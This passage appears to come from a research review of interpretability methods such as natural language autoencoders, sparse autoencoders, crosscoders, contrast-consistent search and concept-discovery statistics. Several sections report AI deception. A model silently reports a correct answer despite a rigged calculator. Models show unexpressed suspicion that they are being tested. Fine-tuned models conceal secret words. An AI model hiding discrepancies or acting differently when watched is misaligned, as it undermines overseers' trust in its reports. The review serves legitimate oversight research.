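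Šekrst and Geld (2026) generalize this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a text that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second model may need only the part about the words to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector. The score therefore measures how well a text identifies the activation, but not whether the text is right about what the activation does.

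Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related prediction on a released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. He had the NLA's second model turn the verbalizer's text about an activation back into a vector, then compared that vector with the real activation. It was closer to the activation than vectors made from texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then compared the original text with versions in which another model had changed a single claim, for instance from trademarks to copyright. The original text's vector was closer only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with chance.

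With only 35 usable cases, the test could easily miss a moderate ability to tell true claims from false ones. It also assumes that the verbalizer's own text is true, although such texts contain many false details. If a claim was already false before it was changed, the original text should have no advantage over the altered one, and such cases would pull the result towards 50%. Finally, every claim was about the conversation, so anyone could check it by reading the transcript. The test doesn't cover what people most want from an NLA, which is a true account of the model's processing.

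### What the defenders say

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains. They also say that their starting data "leads the witness", since it consists of Claude's guesses about what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They offer several arguments in their defence.

One reason to think a concept comes from the representation is that nobody asks the verbalizer a question. Its texts about Claude Opus 4.6 kept mentioning Russian, which nobody had suggested, so it couldn't have been agreeing with a suggestion. This is a good reply to the shekel problem, though a verbalizer can also guess without being asked. A second reason, offered as speculation, is that the verbalizer sees only one activation and not the whole conversation, which should leave it less to reason from. But Li and colleagues' results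 show that a name can be enough to guess from.

The researchers' main defence is that they confirmed their findings by other methods. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer and relied on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

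In another case, the system prompt described a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number even though the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference vector to the model, as they had with "rabbit" and "mouse". The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired output, so it probably did more than make a particular word more likely. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

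Šekrst and Geld accept these findings but credit the other methods for them. Editing the text shows that its words lead to a state that affects the output, but only the experiment on the model shows what that effect is. They also point out that independent checks are available mostly for ordinary behaviour, and that nobody has the true answer to compare with when a goal is hidden.

The two sides disagree most clearly about whether a model suspects that it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the verbalizer's texts indicated such a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of these 10 the model never expressed it. The measure fell or stayed level when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the prompts more realistic. But the verbalizer is a version of Claude and can presumably recognise a benchmark question from the recovered text, so this would also happen if the suspicion were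 the verbalizer's own. The measure also rose and fell when they kept the prompts the same and pushed the model's activations towards or away from a "being tested" direction. This is stronger evidence because it makes recognition of the prompt a less likely explanation. However, as Šekrst and Geld say, the direction may represent something like the artificiality of the prompt and not a belief about being tested.

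### Knowledge the model won't state

Bazzani and Mossing (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs) looked for knowledge that a model has but can't or won't report. They chose a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B for each one in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. For almost every wording, it did better with the descriptions.

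This is the best answer so far to Li and colleagues' baseline, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model that did worse with the full text. But it isn't conclusive, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either version of Qwen by reading the text alone, so a strong enough reader can get the information without any activations. The verbalizer's training may also have made it better than ordinary Qwen at noticing such things in text it recovers from the activations. To test this, someone could train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions directly from the text and use that as the baseline.

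In a second test, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge decided from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. Bazzani and Mossing knew whether it had from rerunning the question without the misleading square. Scores didn't improve after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and several changes to the method didn't help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They also cite a finding that several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

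Scores for maths techniques and historical periods declined after the early rounds of training, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's claim that a better reconstruction isn't the same as a better explanation. A short final phase that rewarded true claims about the text made the descriptions much more accurate, but it could only reward claims a judge could check.

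### Controls

No single control rules out all three routes. The table shows what a researcher can conclude if the real result is clearly better than the control or, for swapped activations, if the explanation changes to fit the new activation.

| Control | What the researcher does | What success rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only baseline | Gives a similar model the input without the vector | That the input and general knowledge are enough for such a model | A stronger model could get the answer from the input |
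| Swapped activations | Gives the explainer an activation from another input, with the same question | That the answer comes from the question or from habit | The explainer recovers the other input's text and guesses from it |
| Shuffled vectors | Reassigns the vectors to inputs at random and repeats the whole search | Luck, an overly flexible probe, or the number of questions tried | The vectors record a related property instead |
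| Randomly initialized subject model | Repeats the search on the same network before training | That the network's design and the input words are enough | The trained model doesn't use the concept |
| Withheld dataset names | Hides dataset and class names from the proposer | That the proposer copied the concepts from the labels | The proposer recognises the data |
| Concepts created after the proposer's training | Uses facts that are newer than the language model, or invented ones | That the language model remembered the concept | The language model guesses it from the input |

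Swapping activations between inputs can't reveal the problem in Li and colleagues' shuffled version. If LIT receives the activation for a different name, it will give a different country and seem to pass the test. To reveal the problem, one has to keep the name and change what the subject model has learned about it, as Li and colleagues did.

Shuffling vectors is most useful when a search tries many questions. With 100 held-out texts, half of them answered "yes", the AUC of a question unrelated to the embedding varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 1,000 such questions would typically reach about 0.69. Repeating the search with shuffled vectors would therefore show that chance can match a real concept's AUC of 0.68, which would look good on its own.

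Comparison with a randomly initialized model guards against a different mistake. Even an untrained network gives different words different vectors, so a probe may well detect texts containing "vaccine". If a probe detects health about as well in the untrained network as in the trained one, its score doesn't show that training taught the network anything about health.

New or invented facts are the best control for remembered knowledge, but they are hard to use with NLAs because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the subject model and so shares its knowledge. This was the case in the test on a deliberately corrupted model. A clean test would train the verbalizer on a copy of the model from before it was corrupted, then apply it to the corrupted model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that NLAs seem to work on other versions of the same model, though they didn't study this carefully.

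### How exposed each approach is

With a fixed list of concepts, there is little risk of mistaking a language model's prior knowledge for what the representation contains if the subject model embeds the concept names itself and a formula does the scoring, as in Simhi and Markovitch's method. Prior knowledge determines which concepts are on the list and can mislead a person who interprets the results, but the cosine scores don't depend on a language model's judgment. The risk grows if someone builds the list from class names or has a language model judge whether the entries fit.

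Prompted language models bring in the most prior knowledge when they propose concepts. Benara and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its knowledge of neuroscience. Cui and colleagues used GSM8K, which has been public for years, so Gemini may well have had prior knowledge of the dataset's faulty answers when it proposed them as a cause of difficulty. But that knowledge couldn't change the difficulty values, which came from the recorded answers of thousands of models.

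How susceptible a trained generator is to substituting prior knowledge for what the representation encodes depends on its reward. The explainer in He et al. is rewarded only if sentences based on its explanation activate the feature. General knowledge can suggest which sentences to try, but it can't make them activate the feature. NLAs are much more susceptible because the two language models that write and read the text have the same background knowledge, and the reward doesn't check each claim separately.

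Methods that start with geometry find their directions or clusters without words, so the language model's prior knowledge mainly affects the names. A language model may name a cluster based on that prior knowledge, so Movva and colleagues check the names on further texts. HARP's agent never sees the input text, but it can still guess concepts from similar snippets. A language model then judged its final concepts.

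People who use these methods can reply, mostly correctly, that prior knowledge is useful for proposing questions and harmful only in scoring them. "Is the text about health?" is an equally good question whether it came from a dictionary, a class name or a lucky guess, provided that a separate test compares its answers with the vectors. A proposer without prior knowledge couldn't write a question at all.

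The reply has two limits. A researcher who gave the proposer the class names can't claim to have discovered those classes, however high the scores are. The reply also holds only if proposing and scoring are separate steps, and people often read a verbalizer's text as both the hypothesis and the evidence for it. Where labels are available, researchers can treat the text as a proposal and test it. For example, if the text describes an essay's author as a native speaker of Korean, they can collect essays by native Korean speakers and by others, and test whether a linear probe separates the two groups' activations on essays it wasn't trained on.

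## What agreement across models shows

A researcher who doubts a concept can use more models to check it in two ways. They can keep the question and its answers and score them on several subject models, fitting a new probe to each model's vectors. They can also keep the subject model and have several answerers label the same inputs.

Adding subject models and adding answerers catch different errors. Suppose "Is the text about health?" scores well on one embedding only because of an accident in its training. A separately trained embedding probably lacks the accident, so the score will drop. Now suppose the answerer says yes to every text with the word "doctor", including one about a doctor of philosophy. Every subject model is tested against the same wrong answers, and all of them may score well because embeddings tend to record which words a text contains. Adding subject models then makes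 the mistake look confirmed. Another answerer would probably expose it by answering no for that text, but adding answerers can't expose the accident in the embedding, because the vectors stay the same.

Agreement between answerers is easy to overstate when a concept is rare. If two answerers each say yes to a random 2% of texts, they agree on about 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

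$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If the two answerers agree on 97% of the texts, kappa is only 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What six models are worth

Agreement across models suggests that a result is not a quirk of one model, but only if the models make errors independently. That is doubtful because language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, developers train some models on the output of others, and many embedding models start from the same few pretrained networks.

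Suppose *n* models each measure something with an error of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big).$$

With *m* independent models it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Six models at ρ = 0.8 therefore count as 6/5 = 1.2 independent models. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ = 1.25. Two models at ρ = 0.2 count as 1.67, so adding one model that differs from the first is better than adding a dozen similar ones.

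Unanimous answers can be just as misleading. If six answerers are each wrong on 10% of texts and their errors are independent, all six are wrong on one text in a million. If they instead all give the same answer, right or wrong, on 80% of texts and answer independently on the rest, the correlation between any two answerers' errors is 0.8. All six are then wrong on 8% of texts, so a unanimous answer is barely more reliable than a single answerer's.

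These values of ρ are only illustrations. Estimating the real one requires some inputs with known answers, to measure how often the answerers make the same mistake. Their rate of agreement isn't enough, because accurate answerers often agree simply by being right. For example, when most of Benara and colleagues' answerers mistook chemistry for maths research, a majority vote would not have corrected the mistake.

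Requiring agreement can also exclude useful results, since a concept found in only one model may be the one worth finding. For instance, the faulty training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers would presumably not affect another company's model, so keeping only the concepts that several models share would discard this kind of result. Agreement is therefore more useful for claims about texts in general than for claims about a particular model.

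### The same model with a different seed

Before comparing two models, it helps to know how consistent a method's results are on one model. Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

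They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to get the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

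Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the explanation identified texts that activate the feature. A single SAE is therefore likely to miss concepts that an SAE from another run would find.

The earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that such positive results came from smaller SAEs with a different design, and they confirm in their own tests that the smaller size and the different design each increase the overlap.

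Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature comes back. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the SAEs had only 16,384 features and the matching rule was looser, since it used only the decoder directions. The result also depended on how the SAE keeps its feature list sparse:

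| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK (keeps the 64 largest entries) | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 version is the most repeatable but reconstructs the activations worst. Longer training of the TopK version didn't remove its unstable features, which levelled off at around 8%.

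A feature can fail to reappear in a second SAE even though that SAE has found the same information. Suppose three related concepts occupy a three-dimensional part of the activation space, and one SAE describes it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which are also perpendicular and of length 1, and cover the same space. But the highest cosine between directions from different SAEs is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the three features counts as having reappeared.

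Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run were hard to match individually with those from another, but the two sets covered nearly the same part of the space. In artificial data with 20 true features squeezed into two dimensions, the SAEs failed to recover those features reliably, though they recovered 80 ordinary ones almost every time. Gerasimov and colleagues say this shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature. A researcher should at least compare the spaces that two sets of features cover before concluding that one set is missing a concept.

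Measuring stability revealed a problem that readable explanations did not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the features' automatic explanations could still score highly.

Keeping only the stable features, however, would tend to remove concepts about spelling and formatting, which are the kind people forget to list. Explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Losing these concepts matters less to someone who wants to know what drives the model's predictions, since removing unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

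### Shared dictionaries

Comparing separately trained SAEs on two models mixes up two kinds of disagreement, one between the models and one between the training runs. A shared dictionary avoids the matching step. In the design that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, called a crosscoder, both models read the same text and a single list of feature strengths *z* has to rebuild both activations. Training minimises

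$$\|h_A - D_A z\|^2 + \|h_B - D_B z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \big(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\big).$$

Feature *j* has one strength, $z_j$, but a separate direction in each model, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. If the length of $d_j^B$ is near zero, the feature seems to belong to model A alone.

The penalty can produce this result by itself. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when it is active, and its true direction in model B has length *b*. The loss for a learned direction of length *x* is then $(b - x)^2 + \lambda x$, which is lowest at *x* = *b* − λ/2, or at zero if *b* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true length of 1 becomes 0.8, but a true length of 0.15 becomes 0, so a concept that is weak in model B looks absent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that this error occurs when crosscoders are used to compare a language model with its chat version, and that keeping the largest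 entries instead of using the penalty reduces it.

Two models can also appear to agree when they record different concepts. A shared strength shows only that two directions are active on the same texts. If one model records hospitals and the other records doctors, and the texts nearly always mention them together, a single feature may cover both concepts.

### Do models converge?

The most ambitious argument for trusting agreement is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. Their main evidence compares which inputs each model places close together. For input *i*, let $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ be its *k* nearest neighbours in models A and B. The alignment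 over *n* inputs is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and *k* = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01. The inputs can be pictures for a vision model and their captions for a language model. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models aligned better with vision models.

The trend depends heavily on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the trend is limited to the overlap between neighbours. Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

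Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the size of the networks distorts the scores. In embeddings with far more dimensions than there are inputs, for instance, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Two models with random vectors then have almost identical tables of similarities and can get a high CKA. Deeper networks also offer more chances to find a close match by chance if a researcher reports the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of another.

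They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling which input in one model is paired with which input in the other, recomputing the score each time, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence on the global measures disappeared. Models of different kinds still agreed significantly on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) goes further in this direction, describing what two models share by listing which of many criteria, from strict to lenient, the pair meets.

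*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the original trend does continue in newer language models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But vision and language models remain far less aligned with each other than models of the same kind are.

Two language models may agree because they have learned from the same reality or because they have learned from the same web pages, and we can't tell which from the overlap score. A vision model trained only on pictures shares much less training data with a language model, so their agreement is better evidence of something outside the data, but the two also agree less. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that, without a better account of what fixes a representation's content, alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. The paper suggests that a stronger hypothesis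 may need to take into account how models use their representations in tasks.

Even if neighbourhoods were proven to converge across models, a particular concept might not recur in each one. In the eight-sentence example, shrinking the first number changed the distances between sentences but not the AUC for health, so two embeddings can place different sentences near each other and still both record a concept. The hypothesis makes it more plausible that broad topics, which shape neighbourhoods, will recur across models, but each question still needs its own score on each model.

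### Moving an explainer to another model

If two models represent concepts in similar ways, a tool trained to explain one of them might work on the other. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAEVerbalizer* with Google's Gemma 3 models. Their explainer, like He and colleagues', takes an SAE feature's direction and writes an explanation. To reuse an explainer built on the 27-billion-parameter model, they trained an adapter, a linear map that predicts the large model's activation from a smaller model's activation on the same token. The adapter turns an activation *x* into *Wx* + *b*. It turns a feature's direction *v* into *Wv*, because *b* cancels out when one subtracts the output without the feature from the output with it.

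A language model judged whether each explanation agreed with the existing one on Neuronpedia. The table shows the percentage that agreed for each of two sets of 1,000 features. The second set was chosen by a stricter quality standard.

| Features from | Explainer | Standard set | Strict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | Its own | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| 1B model | 27B, through adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| 4B model | Its own | 37.6 | 39.4 |
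| 4B model | 27B, through adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 |

The adapter clearly carries over some meaning, since the 27B model without training in explanation agreed on less than 2% of features from its own SAE. The adapter also did much better than Ministral reading Llama's activations without this kind of translation. But the adapter is a linear map fitted to make two spaces correspond, so its success is weak evidence that they corresponded already. The three models are also closely related and divide text into the same tokens. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't show that an explanation is correct. They also ran each configuration only once.

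*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tests even more closely related models, using fine-tuned versions of the model a natural language autoencoder (NLA) was trained on. For each of four models, it uses 20 versions, each trained to conceal a different secret word. The table shows the average change in the share of variance that the original NLA could reconstruct.

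| Original model | Prompts about the secret word | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm except in Llama. Heavy retraining made the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

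Fine-tuned versions of a model are poor independent checks because they inherit nearly everything from the original, but they are much more useful for finding what only one model has. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activation from each version's, and had the NLA describe the difference. With neutral prompts, the descriptions revealed the secret word for most versions. The NLA had never been trained on the fine-tuned versions, so it couldn't have learned the words that way, but it could still guess. It mentioned "book" for nearly every version, so its success with the version that concealed "book" is weak evidence. For Qwen, further training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven versions held out from that training. The descriptions rarely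 named the other versions' words.

Results look more stable when the researcher supplies the concept. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina et al. (2026) identify the neurons responsible for a given concept, such as "cat", and use them to study how a model organises concepts. They report that the resulting representations are stable across models and datasets, and that they match human judgments about as well as people match one another and better than SAE features do. This fits with the seed experiments, because models may well represent "cat" similarly even if two SAEs divide up the space around it differently. But this evidence is about familiar concepts, and a search is most valuable when it finds unfamiliar ones.

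Concepts that match across models may not have the same function in each. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted the internal states of each of three programs that play Go on a small board into 64 clusters, matched the clusters across programs, and transferred one program's strategy to another's clusters. Between two of the programs, transfer won 76.4% of games in one direction and 38.7% in the other. The similarity between the matched clusters was the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference.

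### Scoring the same questions on several embeddings

The most direct check for a concept search is to score one list of generated questions on several embedding models. Sun and colleagues' replacement of AnglE doesn't do this, because the questions and answers changed along with the embedding. Simhi and Markovitch did compare models on identical concepts, but the concepts came from Wikipedia's categories. A suitable experiment could go as follows:

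1. Collect perhaps 1,000 questions from several proposers, and leave out any embedding model that helped to produce them.
2. Have at least two unrelated answerers label the texts without seeing any vectors, and set aside the questions on which they often disagree.
3. Choose embedding models that differ in their pretrained network, training data and developer. Include two training runs of the same model, to show how much agreement one could hope for.
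4. Fit a probe for every question and model, and score it on held-out texts. Use different texts for each model, because an unusual sample would otherwise raise or lower all the scores together.
5. Repeat the scoring with simple word counts in place of an embedding. If these reach an AUC of 0.90 for a question, agreement among the embeddings may only show that they all record words.

Researchers should keep a concept that only one model seems to have, but they should test the difference between models separately. Suppose a question gets an AUC of 0.72 on one embedding and 0.66 on another, each with a standard error of 0.03. The difference is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the two embeddings may well record the concept equally. The largest of several thousand differences will also be partly luck, so researchers should measure it again on new texts.

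If the difference holds up, the other models may still record the concept in a form that a linear probe can't read, so a curved boundary is worth trying on them. If the concept is still missing from those models, the two training runs can help explain where it came from. If both runs have it, it probably comes from that model's data or design, and the training data is the place to look for a cause. If only one run has it, the concept may be real but an accident of that run, which matters to few people other than those who use that particular model.

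## How to test whether a discovered concept is real

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) found a real pattern in language models' activations, but often not the one it was designed to find. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to find a pattern that separates true answers from false ones, without being told which answers are correct. CCS turns each yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and CCS adjusts the activations so that the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average and spread, because otherwise a probe could just detect the last word.

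The next step is to train a linear probe whose output, squeezed between 0 and 1, stands for the probability that a text is true. If the probe gives $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, training minimises the sum over all questions of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. Burns and colleagues expected that few features other than truth would meet these conditions.

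Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. Any way of sorting the questions into two groups, such as by whether they contain an even number of letters, defines a function $h(q)$ that is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If a probe outputs $h(q)$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h(q)$ for the "No" text, its two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. Its loss is therefore zero, which even a perfect truth detector can't improve on.

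A second proof covers imperfect probes. Wherever a probe's answer differs from the desired label, replacing both of its probabilities *p* with 1 − *p* gives the desired answer at exactly the same loss. This requires the second term of the loss to treat high and low probabilities alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the formula. The proofs show that a low loss is no reason to expect truth, so the result depends on which feature is easiest to find. They don't show that a linear probe can express each of these labellings or that training will find it.

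### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on film reviews, using the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, CCS could tell positive reviews from negative ones. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two methods that don't use consistency, clustering and taking the direction of greatest variation, also identified the word.

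A more realistic version added whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the prompt showed Alice answering questions about a text's topic correctly, except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting point.

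Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. Representing what different people believe helps a language model predict what they write, and a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth.

Later methods are much better, but they still depend on the desired concept being prominent. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) search for true/false labels that don't contradict one another, each of which a language model can predict from the others. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones at judging solutions to school maths problems and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. But the method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which poem was better. They had deliberately made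 this task impossible by giving no hint that the sun mattered.

Success on standard datasets may also be weak evidence of success on harder cases, according to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. The methods also performed poorly when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, or when some questions had no correct answer. Combining several predictors, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, only partly helped.

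A test of a discovered concept is useless if every rival concept would also pass it. This weakness in CCS did not show up on the original datasets because truth, or something close to it, happened to be their most prominent feature.

### A thousand questions

A worthless question can also pass the test by luck. At the 5% significance level, each worthless question has a 5% chance of passing, so about 50 of 1,000 will. If all the questions tested are worthless, all the discoveries are false, as Janik and Sankaran (2022) point out in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*.

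A high proportion of discoveries can be false even when some concepts are real. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, gives the example of 10,000 concepts, of which 100 are real. If the test detects all 100 and also passes 5% of the other 9,900, it produces 595 discoveries, of which 495 (83%) are false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, each must pass at the 0.00005 level, which keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%. This stricter level also makes weak but real concepts fail. On 100 held-out texts, half of them with the answer yes, a single question needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass at the 5% level, while each of 1,000 questions needs about 0.73 to pass after the correction. With 1,000 texts, the required AUCs are about 0.53 and 0.57, so more texts can offset most of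 the correction's effect.

A less strict aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of discoveries that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Janik and Sankaran proposed for screening directions in an image classifier, starts from each question's p-value, the probability that a worthless question would score at least as well. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *j* at which

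$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m} \times 0.05,$$

and accepts the first *j* questions. For example, if the 60th of 1,000 p-values is 0.003 and no later one meets its limit, the procedure accepts 60 questions. About three worthless questions in 1,000 would have a p-value that low, and three is 5% of 60.

The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain mild ways, which is rarely true of questions from a concept search. For example, "Is it about health?", "Is it about disease?" and "Does it mention a hospital?" get similar answers, so an unusual sample of texts can make all three look good at once.

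### Intervals for every concept at once

Carlson developed a method that allows for such overlaps. The first draft appeared in late 2025 and the current one in September 2026. Its purpose is to find out how texts differ, for instance how people's written answers change after they receive new information:

1. Run each text through a language model with a ready-made SAE, and record which of roughly 10,000 features become active.
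2. For each feature, estimate a quantity of interest, such as how much more often it appears in one group of texts than in the other.
3. Test all the features together. Resampling the data shows how the estimates vary with one another, so the correction doesn't have to assume the worst case.
4. Have a language model describe only the features that pass, and score each description on texts that were not used to write it.

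The third step also produces a confidence interval for every feature. Among 10,000 ordinary 95% intervals, about 500 would miss the true value. In large samples, Carlson's intervals have at most a 5% chance of *k* or more misses, where *k* is a small number the researcher chooses. With *k* = 1, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. A larger *k* allows a few misses but makes real differences easier to detect. The method can work with a few hundred texts, even though it tests far more concepts than that.

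This framework is for studying data, but it could also be used to name a direction in an embedding. One would replace the group with the text's position along the direction and test how strongly each feature is associated with it. The intervals would then show the size of each association, which a list of significant concepts doesn't. In a big enough sample, an AUC of 0.52 can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

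The statistical guarantee applies to the features, not their names. It requires the rule for deciding whether a text has a concept to be independent of the texts under study. A ready-made SAE meets this condition if it wasn't trained on those texts, but the condition fails if a language model reads them before writing its questions.

The search loop breaks the same condition if the proposer sees the scores on held-out texts and writes new questions to improve them. Those texts are then no longer held out, and after ten rounds some questions will fit the peculiarities of that sample. A third set of texts, unused until the search is over, solves this. Only the finalists need testing on it, so with 20 finalists the Bonferroni level is 0.0025 instead of 0.00005, and the AUC needed on 100 texts falls from 0.73 to about 0.66.

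### Does the description predict new cases?

A pattern that passes these tests is probably not due to chance, but its description may still be wrong. The usual first check is *detection scoring*, in which a language model reads the description and a set of new inputs, then predicts which inputs activate the feature. In a variant called *fuzzing*, some words in the inputs are marked, and the model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

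Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, extended detection scoring to images, where researchers had mostly relied on CLIP similarity or their own impressions. They first tested the score on artificial faces with known attributes. The correct descriptions got an F1 score of 88.2% and descriptions written by GPT-4.1 got 85.2%, compared with 50% for random answers. The correct descriptions scored below 100% because the attribute probes were not fully accurate.

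For SAE features of faces, tissue samples and satellite images, the best settings scored only about 67% to 71%. These scores are hard to interpret because the description may be poor, or the feature may not match anything a short phrase can express.

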